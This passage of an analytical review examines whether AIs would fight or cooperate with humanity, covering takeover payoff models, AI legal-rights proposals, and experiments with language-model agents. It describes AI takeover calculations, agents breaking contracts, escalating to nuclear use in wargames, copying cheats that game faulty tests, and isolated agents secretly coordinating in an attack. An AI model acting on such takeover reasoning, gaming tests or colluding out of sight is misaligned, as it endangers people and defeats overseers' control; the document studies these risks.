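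The symmetry isn't complete. Nelson and Christiano identified specific simulators, human survivors, who would have an obvious motive to reward mercy, and it is harder to think of anyone with an equally strong motive to reward extermination. Turchin adds that an AI can reverse a decision to spare people but not a decision to kill them, so if it is unsure what the watchers want, it has some reason to wait. This seems to be the best argument in his message, although waiting has drawbacks too, and the reason to wait would disappear once the AI had learned enough.

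Reasoning from tiny probabilities is a problem even without hostile watchers. If an AI acts on a one-in-a-billion chance that it is being tested, it should also act on a one-in-a-billion chance that people will find some way to defeat it. A reader of *Alignment by default*, a post that argued from the simulation hypothesis, added that sparing people might slow the AI's expansion and leave it exposed for longer to aliens or a nearby exploding star. Turchin replies that the chance of being in a simulation isn't tiny and may be above one half. But for the AI to have a reason to spare people, whoever runs the simulation must also care how it treats them, which is much less likely.

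An AI that took every remote threat seriously would be dangerous, because anyone could control it by inventing a terrible enough punishment. Turchin recognized that other people might try to influence an AI through published messages and hoped that his would be the first and last, but he can't stop anyone from writing another.

Deterrence would work best on an AI that was easily satisfied. Bostrom observes that people would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1% chance of a hundred. An AI with similar preferences would hardly mind giving up a billionth of its resources and would be very reluctant to risk the rest. An AI that valued every additional galaxy as much as the first would be harder to deter and would have more reason to dismantle Earth for its resources.

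A watcher who valued diversity might also settle for an archive, as Pjeby's remark about human DNA suggested. For a more thorough archive, the AI could scan people's brains before killing them. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store these scans and sell them to aliens. Turchin seems to have anticipated something similar, because one section of his message asks an AI that is going to kill people to do it reversibly. Storing people this way would free the planet for other uses and still keep the AI's options open, which weakens Turchin's argument for waiting.

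## Would trade and legal rights make peace pay for humans and AIs?

An AI that might lose a fight with humanity has to weigh attempting a takeover against whatever it gets by staying under human control. People can influence that choice by making a takeover harder and by making it more rewarding to stay, for example by letting the AI own property and trade.

### When a takeover pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models an AI's choice between staying under human control and seizing control. The AI earns a reward of 1 for each time step it runs, and its discount factor is 0.99. While people control it, there is a 1% chance at each step that they will shut it down permanently. If it seizes control, it incurs a one-off penalty *C*, and nobody can switch it off afterward.

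If the AI cooperates, it has a 0.99 chance of surviving each step and discounts the next one by 0.99, so each step is worth 0.9801 times the one before:

1 + 0.9801 + 0.9801² + … = 1/(1 − 0.9801) ≈ 50.25.

If it seizes control, it spends the first step on the takeover and then collects its reward forever:

0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ + … − *C* = 99 − *C*.

The AI therefore gains from a takeover if it means giving up less than 48.75 in reward, or almost 49 steps' worth. Even a 1% risk of shutdown roughly halves the value of the AI's future here. The threshold also depends on how patient the AI is. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk of shutdown would give up only about 3.7 steps of reward to be free.

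With no risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth 100, while even a takeover without losses is worth only 99. Such a takeover becomes the better choice once the chance of shutdown exceeds roughly one in 10,000 per step.

The model also assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If an attempt doesn't reduce the payoff from success, but failure leaves the AI with nothing, its expected payoff is 99 times the chance of success. That exceeds 50.25 only if the chance is above about 51%. An AI with worse odds would do better to accept the risks of living with people.

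Saklakov argues that peace can't be stable if the AI loses nothing by attacking, because people who understand its incentives will shut it down first. His remedy is alignment, in which developers give the AI values that make a takeover unattractive to it. Trade could be another remedy. In the formulas, the AI gets the same reward per step whether or not people control it. If trade with people raised that reward to 2 per step for as long as the AI cooperated, cooperation would be worth 100.5, more than even a takeover that was certain to succeed and involved no losses.

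### The trap under present law

Salib and Goldstein (2026) offer the most detailed plan for making cooperation more rewarding. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they propose giving some AIs the basic legal rights that corporations already have. The plan is for AIs of "moderate power", which stand some chance in a fight with humanity but could also lose. People can control weaker AIs without giving them rights, and much stronger ones would have little reason to care about the law.

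Under present law, a moderately powerful AI would be somebody's property. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth less to the owner than a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%, so the owner has reason to delete or retrain it. Courts and police would back the owner, so the AI has reason to resist and to disable anyone who might help the owner. Each side also has reason to make its attack decisive, because a partial attack invites retaliation.

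Salib and Goldstein represent this with the following payoffs, the AI's first:

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These are the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma multiplied by 1,000, so both sides attack. The authors acknowledge that other games might fit the situation, but they chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape.

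Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to delete it. A contract not to attack wouldn't help either, because if one side broke it and won, there might be nobody left to bring a case and no court to hear it.

### Why a right not to be harmed is not enough

A more obvious reform would be to forbid owners to delete an AI or rewrite its goals without its consent. Owners could still make it work for them almost all the time. In this version of the game, humans choose whether to exploit the AI or leave it alone, and the AI chooses whether to attack or obey:

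| | Humans exploit the AI | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI obeys** | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

In the only equilibrium now, humans exploit the AI and the AI obeys. This is peaceful, but humans would be less safe if they were kinder and left the AI alone, because it would then gain by attacking them.

The arrangement is also fragile. The AI will attack unless it gets more than 1,000, and humans will stop exploiting it unless they get more than 3,000. Together they need more than 4,000, and they have 5,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but no division could satisfy both sides.

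Even when the payoffs favor peace, the AI may not believe that people will keep their promise. Whatever the right gives to the AI comes out of the human share, so people will always be tempted to withdraw it. They will be more tempted if they expect the AI to grow stronger, since they may want to act while they still can. An AI that foresees this faces the same payoffs as in the first table.

### How contracts change the game

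Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue anyone who wrongfully harms them. Their first example is a single sale, in which a seller has goods worth 1 to her and 6 to a buyer, who could pay 3 for them. If both keep the bargain, each ends up with 3. But without a court, they are in the original prisoner's dilemma, so they don't trade, and each is left with 1. If courts enforce the contract, a party that breaks it must pay damages and legal costs and ends up with 2, so both do better by keeping the bargain.

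An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time to use as it likes, then design another for more computing time. A court can enforce each deal because no single deal settles who controls the world. Property rights let the AI keep what it earns, and the right to sue stops people from threatening to destroy it unless it accepts their terms.

In the full model, the two sides can keep trading, earning 3 points each per exchange, or either can attack, which ends the game with the payoffs in the first table. After 1,667 exchanges each side has earned 5,001 points, slightly more than a successful surprise attack would yield. Salib and Goldstein conclude that peaceful trade is worth more than conquest in the long run. They leave out discounting, and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed.

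That isn't right, because with a discount factor of 0.99, an endless series of 3-point exchanges is worth 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300, so no number of them would be worth 5,000. Trade would have to yield more than 50 points per round, or the discount factor would have to be above 0.9994. The argument may still hold, because people and AIs could make billions of contracts at once. But it then depends on how much that trade is worth compared with what an attacker could seize, which we can't determine from the model.

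The model also favors peace by assuming that an attacker ends up with 5,000 in total whenever it attacks, and so forfeits everything it has earned from trade. A real attacker would probably keep most of its earnings, so it would compare the loot only with *future* trade. It would also keep producing things after the war. For peace to pay, trade therefore has to be worth more than what the AI could do alone with humanity's resources, as in the case where a single betrayal eliminates the partner.

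### Trade and trust

Even if trade is worth more than conquest, two sides that each expect the other to attack will both attack. Salib and Goldstein call this a stag hunt. It resembles the earlier prisoner's dilemma with a fine for betrayal, where mistrust alone could prevent cooperation.

The more profitable trade is, the less trust the two sides need. Let *T* be the total value of trade to the AI, and let *q* be the probability that humans will trade instead of attacking. The AI can expect *qT* from trading and 5,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) from attacking.

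| Total value of trade to the AI | Confidence in humans it needs before trading is better |
|---|---|
| 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 6,000 | 50% |
| 15,000 | 9% |

Trade could keep the peace even between parties that are quite suspicious of each other if it is much more profitable than conquest, but it does almost nothing for peace if it is only slightly more profitable. The potential of very profitable trade seems to be the strongest part of the case for AI rights. One proposal is to grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to attack. People would be giving up some of what they could extract from those AIs, which would be evidence that they meant to cooperate.

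There is some evidence that trade encourages peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But the groups in these studies were all human and had roughly equal abilities, and none could replace another group's workers with copies of its own members.

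A little economic integration could even make things worse. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, a draft forum post, varies the payoffs in the first table, starting with an AI that manages supply chains and helps run the electricity grid while people still operate the power plants. Peace is worth 3,500 to each side, but the AI would get 4,000 by attacking people who didn't fight back. People can foresee the attack, so both sides attack and get 500 each. That is half of what they got from war in the original game, because they destroy infrastructure that both were using. If the AI depends heavily on human workers, peace is worth 4,000 to it and a surprise attack only 3,000. These numbers are invented, but some ties could plausibly make a war more destructive without preventing it.

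### What people could still sell

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer. If an AI wanted only their land or computers, this reason for peace would disappear once it had bought that property. In the long run, the argument therefore holds only if AIs still want to buy human work.

Salib and Goldstein think AIs will probably become more efficient than people at every task that AIs value. Like Hall, they answer that people may still have a comparative advantage, because they give up less than the AI does to produce some things. Suppose that an AI with a fixed number of chips, and a person, could each spend an hour designing drugs or repairing servers:

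| | Designs in an hour | Repairs in an hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI** | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| **Person** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The AI is better at both jobs, but in the time it takes to make one repair, it could produce 10 designs. If it needs ten repairs, it can spend an hour on them and produce 100 fewer designs, or hire ten people for an hour and give each of them 5 designs. Hiring them leaves the AI with 50 more designs than doing the repairs itself, and each worker gets 5 designs for an hour in which they would otherwise have produced 1.

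The authors argue that this trade can become more valuable as AIs improve. That depends on what the AIs get better at. If the AI became ten times better at design alone, it could make 100 designs in the time it takes to do one repair, so it would have reason to trade up to 100 designs for a repair. If it became ten times better at repairs alone, it could make just 1 design in the time it takes to do one repair, the same as a person, and neither would gain from trade.

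An AI can copy itself, so it is more likely to run short of chips or energy than of time. Salib and Goldstein think a shortage of chips would be good for human workers, because people don't need AI chips to live. A shortage of energy would be much worse, because people need energy too. An AI that could get more work out of the same energy than people could would have reason to take it and "let humans starve in the dark". Salib and Goldstein hope that a very capable AI would build fusion reactors, so that it would again be short of chips rather than energy.

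Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. In the table, the price of a repair can be anywhere between 1 and 10 designs. If food and housing cost a worker 12 designs for every hour worked, nobody could live on the wages, even though every sale left both sides better off. If many people were competing for a few repair jobs, the price would probably be close to 1 design.

Salib and Goldstein suggest that people could become immensely wealthy by maintaining chips that AIs value highly. But the AI in this example would never give more than 10 designs for a repair, however valuable the server was, because it could always do the job itself.

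Comparative advantage also doesn't protect people from having their property seized, as Nesov pointed out on Less Wrong. Hiring ten people saves this AI 50 designs an hour. If taking their land and electricity would let it produce 80 extra designs an hour, after subtracting what it loses in the attack, it would do better to get rid of them.

The authors accept that their plan fails if people have nothing useful to sell and can't inflict serious losses on an attacker. They reply that an AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful before it could ignore the losses from a war. It would need cheap weapons that killed people without damaging anything it wanted, and that worked before people could destroy those things.

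Salib and Goldstein also expect markets to slow the loss of human jobs. Prices would show people which skills AIs would pay for, and AIs might invest in technology that made human workers more useful. The law could forbid AIs from improving at certain jobs, though this would deprive people of some of AI's benefits. They worry that AI progress could make human skills obsolete within years, faster than people can retrain.

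### Can AIs trust people to keep the bargain?

An AI with property but no vote might fear that a future government would tax away everything it owns. Salib and Goldstein reply that such a tax would also destroy the trade that benefits people. Foreign companies and immigrants often can't vote either, and few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless.

One of the paper's own examples suggests that gains from trade may not protect a trading partner. The Portuguese Inquisition seized the property of wealthy Jewish merchants, although this badly damaged the country's trade. The Inquisition kept the money, while merchants and their customers bore the losses. Humanity isn't a single trader either, so a government that wanted an AI's savings might not care much about what everyone else would lose.

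The authors think it would be fairly safe to grant AIs rights too early, because people would unite to override those rights if some AIs did something terrifying. This reassurance to people also weakens the authors' promise to AIs, since a law-abiding AI might worry about losing everything because of what a different AI had done.

### What if AIs grow rich?

AIs could spend their earnings on weapons, political influence or research that made them more capable. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights would still reduce the danger overall. Weak AIs couldn't do much harm with the money. If the first AIs to get rights were already overwhelmingly powerful, humans would die whether or not AIs had rights. Without rights, moderately powerful AIs would have attacked immediately, so at worst granting them rights would delay the war.

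A delay can still be bad if people would have won the earlier war and can't win the later one. Suppose war is certain without rights, and people have an even chance of winning it. Rights prevent war 70% of the time, but people lose any war that comes later. Rights then raise people's chance of coming through safely from 50% to 70%. But if the chance of war without rights were only 40%, people would avoid war 60% of the time and win it another 20%, for a total of 80%, so granting rights would make things worse. The case for rights relies heavily on the claim that conflict is nearly certain without them. That claim comes from the payoffs Salib and Goldstein chose, and better ways of controlling AIs could make it false.

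An AI's growing wealth could also put people in the position of Powell's declining side, which has a reason to attack early. Salib and Goldstein think trade avoids this problem because both sides gain from it. Trade does give both sides more to lose by fighting, but if the AI gains power faster than people do, trade may also speed up the decline that people fear.

Their main safeguard is to attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human oversight, buying weapons or acquiring political influence, and require them to report how they use their computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a violation helped an AI toward overwhelming power, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone. Fines and trading bans could deter an AI that owned property, but not one with nothing to lose.

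People could also make sure that AIs continue to have a lot to lose from war. An off-switch that worked only some of the time, or a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips if AIs attacked, might be enough. Losing those chips would probably hurt an AI much more than it would hurt people.

### Would AIs obey the rest of the law?

Barnett made a similar proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He argued that an AI which expects people to shut it down or modify it has good reason to hide its goals. People then have to watch it more closely, which gives it more reason to deceive them. An AI that could legally pursue its goals might negotiate openly instead. He thought people should combine this freedom with some controls on AIs. In *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025), he distinguished giving AIs legal autonomy from merely protecting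 them from harm.

A critic in the comments compared the proposal to ending burglary by giving burglars the money. Wherever the legal limits are set, an AI that would gain by breaking them will look for ways to do so without getting caught.

Barnett replied that people have different goals too, but mostly live in peace because of their institutions. He imagined an AI with roughly human abilities that wants only paperclips. If it steals, people may imprison or deactivate it, and it will make no paperclips in the meantime. If it can own property, it can buy paperclips instead. Barnett thought few AIs would want to break a well-designed law just for the sake of breaking it.

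The critic answered that the paperclip AI might get even more paperclips if it could own property and also secretly start a pandemic, since AIs don't get sick. He also thought Barnett underestimated how much human societies rely on people wanting to fit in, a trait AIs might not share.

The critic's example was an AI that could double its wealth by causing a pandemic that killed some of the people it dealt with, with a 40% chance of getting caught. If it has 100 units and loses everything when caught, it can expect to end up with 0.6 × 200 = 120 units if it commits the crime. To deter it, people would need a better than even chance of catching it. If the crime would multiply its wealth by ten, they would need a better than 90% chance. Barnett is right that property gives an AI something to lose, but an AI can't lose more than it has, so the threat of losing its property won't deter every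 crime.

Barnett had also cited Fearon's argument that rational agents can usually find a deal they prefer to fighting. The critic pointed out that in this case the deal is extortion, with people paying the AI not to release the pandemic. An AI that could profit from a secret attack might not be able to threaten one openly. If people did pay, that AI or another could demand far more five minutes later.

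He thought AIs might also act together. If none of them cared about people, they could all gain by agreeing to kill all humans and divide up their property. Contracts and property are fairly safe in ordinary markets partly because no single trader can overthrow the courts, but a large enough coalition of AIs might be able to.

Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs the right to copy themselves without oversight, and they accept that legal rights might no longer keep the peace if an AI could easily coordinate with many copies of itself. Their model treats all AIs as a single player, so peace requires trade to be worth more to AIs as a group than everything they could take from humanity together. AIs with different goals might quarrel over how to divide what they took, but this would protect people less as AIs became better at making binding promises to one another.

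## How do today's AI agents behave when they can cooperate or exploit one another?

The arguments so far have mostly concerned ideal agents that always find their best move, but researchers can also test real ones. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read the rules of almost any game in plain English and pick a move. Researchers can therefore have models play the prisoner's dilemma thousands of times and count how often they betray each other.

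### Do more capable models cooperate more?

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested language-model agents in GovSim, a simulation in which they shared a resource such as a fishery. Fish left in the water bred, but if the agents caught too many, the stock collapsed. Only the most powerful models of the day could sustain the resource, and even the best of them succeeded less than 54% of the time. The agents did better when they could talk to each other. Many failures seemed to happen because the agents didn't work out how a big catch would affect later ones.

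In contrast to earlier results, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that models trained to reason step by step become free-riders in games like the public goods game. In a public goods game, each player can keep its money or pay it into a common pot, which grows before everyone shares it equally. Suppose three players have 1 point each, and every point in the pot becomes 1.5. A player who pays in gets back only half a point from its own contribution. If all three pay in, each ends up with 1.5 points, but a player who keeps its point while the others pay in ends up with 2.

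*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the problem isn't limited to reasoning models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the older GPT-4o, and the small model Qwen3-30B. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, this public goods game, and two other games in which each player can gain at the group's expense. They were told to maximize their own points, and made more than 50,000 decisions in all. In games played only once, the newer models defected almost every time. GPT-4o still cooperated about half the time in three of the four games, and scored worse than it would have if everyone had defected.

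These findings are compatible with GovSim. An agent that empties a fishery will soon have nothing to catch, so foresight makes it more careful. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that thinks ahead learns only that defecting earns it more points. A model that defects after being told to maximize its own points has understood the game. More capable models seem to be better at working out their incentives, and whether this makes them more cooperative depends on the incentives.

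### What brings cooperation back

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the incentives in four ways. In the first version, models played the same partner repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In the second, they changed partners every round but could see how each new partner had behaved before. In the third, they could hand their move to a mediator that followed a published plan, such as cooperating only if everyone else had also handed over their move. In the fourth, they could sign contracts that made payments depend on what each player did. The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves and voted on them.

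The table shows the average payoff under each arrangement, on a scale from universal defection (0%) to universal cooperation (100%). The last column gives the result of a simulation in which users gradually switched to the models that scored best.

| Arrangement | Average across all models | After users switch to better-scoring models |
|---|---|---|
| Single round, no help | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, including the records of past partners' partners | 23% | not calculated |
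| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | almost 100% |

In theory, all of these arrangements can sustain full cooperation, given enough information about past behavior. In the prisoner's dilemma the models played, this requires at least a 50% chance of another round, and the actual chance was 80%. In practice, how well the models used each arrangement varied. GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to use the mediator even when it would have benefited them. More capable models therefore cooperated less when nothing rewarded cooperation, and made better use of the arrangements that rewarded it.

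Reputation was surprisingly bad at promoting cooperation. Models cooperated less with a partner who had just cooperated than with one who had no record, and more information about a partner's history reduced cooperation further. They also cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what the theory of repeated games suggests. These results are some evidence against the hope that an AI might spare humanity to protect its reputation among other AIs. But they come from only one set of games, and the models might do better with a simpler summary of what a good record looks like.

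Average payoffs can also be high when individual payoffs are very unequal. Under contracts, the two versions of Gemini earned 106% and 114% of the full-cooperation payoff, because other players paid them. Claude earned 56%, and Tewolde and colleagues describe it as sometimes overly nice. In the simulation, this inequality mostly disappeared as the models that occasionally defected lost users.

### When agents write their own contracts

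A program carried out the contracts in those games, so no player could sign one and then break it. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) compared enforced agreements with promises that players could break. Two copies of the same model had to cross a board of red and blue squares, using up a chip of the matching color for each step. One had red chips and the other had blue, so on some boards neither could finish alone. Each could promise to use its own chips for some of the other's later steps.

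Six models, mostly smaller or older than the ones Tewolde and colleagues used, played 80 boards, mostly once each, and broke 32% of these promises on average. In both the Qwen and Llama families, the larger model was more reliable. The small Qwen model broke 94% of its promises and the large one 39%, while the small Llama model broke 53% and the large one 13%. But size was not the only factor, since the relatively small Claude Haiku 4.5 broke only 1% and GPT-4.1 broke 23%.

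Contracts written as code, which moved the chips automatically, raised the players' combined score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where each player needed the other, both finished 79% of the time with a coded contract and 61% of the time with no contract. With a contract in ordinary language, which another model interpreted at each step, both finished only 46% of the time, less often than with no contract. Both kinds of contract covered about the same number of steps, usually slightly fewer than the players needed. But players with an ordinary-language contract made fewer of the extra trades they still needed, often because they thought the contract already covered them.

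On other boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Coded contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. The stronger player may have failed to notice its advantage rather than chosen to be generous. When the contracts divided points instead of steps, which made the advantage easier to see, one player took all the promised points in 39% of these games. Take-it-or-leave-it offers earned the stronger player an average of 7.4 points, as Fearon's model would predict.

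In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6-Sol negotiate catering contracts that nobody enforced. A customer paid in some weeks and a supplier delivered meals in others. The models reached agreement in 159 of 162 negotiations, but when prices and losses were unpredictable, many of the deals left at least one side worse off.

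In a further 4,860 games, each model had to carry out a ready-made contract with a programmed partner. Even when the partner kept to the contract for as long as the model did, the models broke it in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6-Sol broke it most often, in 90% of its games as a customer. It typically withheld the last payment once all the food had arrived, which is what game theory predicts when both sides know which round is the last. It scored about 366 points as a customer, only about 6% more than the 344 scored by a program that kept its word.

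The models broke easy contracts about as often as hard ones, so difficulty wasn't the main reason for the breaches. An analysis of their written reasoning classed 94% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, though it relied on another model's judgment and the researchers call it preliminary. When the instructions forbade unprovoked breaches, or mentioned that the two sides would deal with each other again, the models broke far fewer contracts (3% to 13%) but also earned less.

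The experiments suggest that a signed agreement does little by itself, which is why Fearon's gunslingers needed a sheriff. Contracts worked well when a program carried them out, and the prospect of future business helped when nothing else enforced the deal. The results don't support Waser's idea that intelligence brings a commitment to cooperation, since some of the most capable models tested broke their word to a cooperative partner for a small profit.

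### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested how models behave when a conflict is already under way. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, lasting 329 turns in total. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match it. The actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

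In a simulation, Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79%, and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, but only because random accidents built into the simulation escalated its choices.

Eight of the options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them on any turn. At most, losing sides sometimes reduced the violence. The models wrote at length about strategy but never tried the kind of concession that keeps the peace in Fearon's model. Payne wonders whether training has taught them to escalate but not to yield, or whether they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

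GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. In games with no set end, it was cautious, used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of them and lost them all. In games with a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75%. The scenarios with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not fully explain the difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, found much calmer behavior in a much larger test. They asked eight models to choose from a list of options in 151 scenarios, varying the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the scenarios about escalation, no model chose to use nuclear weapons in more than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models chose to threaten nuclear use much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers.

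Some of the gap arises because Payne's study counted games, while the other counted answers. Payne's crises lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with an independent 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them at least once in about 28% of games. That is still far below 64%, so something about playing through a crisis probably matters too, such as an opponent who keeps escalating or the goal of winning. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap.

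Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For about a quarter of these prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models picked a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% of the time when advising the United States. On arms control, some models refused to cooperate about 70% of the time. But when the researchers let them reject the listed options on a few of these questions, all 14 answers that did so proposed cooperating under certain conditions. Offering only "cooperate" and "do not cooperate" can therefore make a model look more hostile than it is.

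Presentation matters in other ways. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Some recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe another wargame between AI players with nuclear weapons and say they don't know where the escalation comes from.

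### How cheating spreads

Agents that work in groups can also learn bad behavior from each other. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that wrote computer programs. Each problem came with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Agents could act honestly by submitting a correct program that failed or by reporting the fault, or they could break their instructions and write a program that produced the wrong answer the test expected.

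In the main experiments, which all used the model GPT-5.6-luna, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still copied it. A warning from an honest teammate cut cheating to 20% when the system hadn't yet labeled the cheat as accepted, but 82% of agents cheated despite the warning when it had. Vaid also planted a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

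The 94% figure doesn't apply to every model. When they could see one accepted cheat, 86% of GPT-4.1 agents and 58% of GPT-5.6-terra agents cheated. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This may not hold in other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

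It's also unclear how long the effect lasts. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. The agents may also have copied the cheat partly because a teammate had shown them how to pass an otherwise impossible test, whether or not they took the accepted label as permission.

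Vaid's results show that an agent's behavior when alone can be a poor guide to its behavior in a group, and that agents are much less likely to follow a rule once they see that they can gain by breaking it. The results don't show that agents learn from each other to betray *each other*, because the cheating exploited a bad test and whoever relied on it, and did not harm the other agents.

Agents can also cooperate well at the expense of outsiders. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation had communicated with each other during a test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026).

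### Is training to blame?

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, think the problem starts with how developers build AI. Developers train models on a fixed collection of text, then train them to score well on a fixed measure of quality and evaluate them on fixed tests. None of these react to what the model does. Trivedi and colleagues call this approach "solipsistic" because it treats the world as if nobody else in it made decisions.

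The usual mathematics of training makes the same assumption. The probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) that taking action *a* in situation *s* will lead to situation *s*′ doesn't depend on the AI's general way of behaving, or policy. Once people start using the AI, others notice its policy and adjust, so the probabilities change. The more aggressively an AI exploits a pattern in other people's behavior, the more reason they have to change that pattern.

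Trivedi and colleagues imagine AI systems that compete for restaurant tables by making bookings they may not use. The restaurants' systems respond by overbooking. Soon, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get dinner, although every system is doing what its designers asked. Trivedi and colleagues define cooperation as the process by which a society reaches one of the better equilibria. They argue that AI systems won't learn to do this from more training on fixed tasks, however capable they become.

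Payne's games contain a good example of self-defeating exploitation. In one, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's restraint for weakness. GPT-5.2 then escalated and won. Gemini twice cited GPT-5.2's habit of not carrying out its threats just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it. Vaid's results also support the objection to testing models alone.

The evidence gives less support to the prediction that such systems won't cooperate. The models that Tewolde and colleagues tested went from almost no cooperation to most of what was possible as soon as they had contracts, with no new training. They mostly explained their choices by self-interest. This fits the title of Trivedi and colleagues' paper less well than it fits their proposed remedy, which includes designing institutions along with the AI. It suggests that a "solipsistic" AI can cooperate quite well inside institutions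 that somebody else has built and can defend.

Adapting to others isn't enough by itself to produce cooperation either. When Tewolde and colleagues let the mix of models change in response to results, cooperation grew under contracts, mediators and repeated play, but in single rounds it fell from 7% to 2%. That simulation selected among finished models rather than training them, so it's only a partial test. Settling the question would require comparing models trained on fixed tasks with models trained among partners that adapt, and none of these experiments did that. Still, the difference between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-luna in Vaid's experiments suggests that training details matter a great deal, even when developers build models in broadly similar ways.

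### What games with stated payoffs can show

In most of these games, the researchers told the models what every outcome was worth and told them to get as much as they could. The results show how well a model works out what its instructions require, but they are much weaker evidence of what it would do with goals of its own. Broken contracts fell sharply when Sajja and colleagues changed the instructions, which suggests that the request to maximize profit caused many of the original breaches. It also suggests that AI agents may break contracts if the people who deploy them ask for profit and don't mention honesty.

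The games also leave out the moves that matter most in the argument about humanity. No player could overthrow the program that enforced the contracts, or permanently eliminate a trading partner and take what it owned. Touchent's game comes closer, because only one side has nuclear weapons and launching them destroys the other side and wins the game. But that counts as winning only because the prompt says so, so the game can't show how much an AI would gain from taking humanity's resources, which the case for peace depends on.

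An AI with a lot to gain from people's trust would have a reason to behave well when little was at stake. Something like this happened in Payne's simulated crises, where Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time when the stakes were low, but acted more aggressively than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases once nuclear weapons were involved. Matlin (2026), in *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts*, argues that wargames with language models can expose failures but can't establish that a system is safe to rely on.

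A rough calculation shows why good behavior in low-stakes tests is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy. Suppose half of all agents are trustworthy and always cooperate in such tests, and the other half would betray people for a big enough prize but cooperate in 95% of them. If an agent cooperates in all ten of its tests, the chance that it is trustworthy rises only from 50% to about 63%. If it defects even once, it is one of the agents that would betray people for a big enough prize.

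## Does variety among AI systems protect against shared failure?

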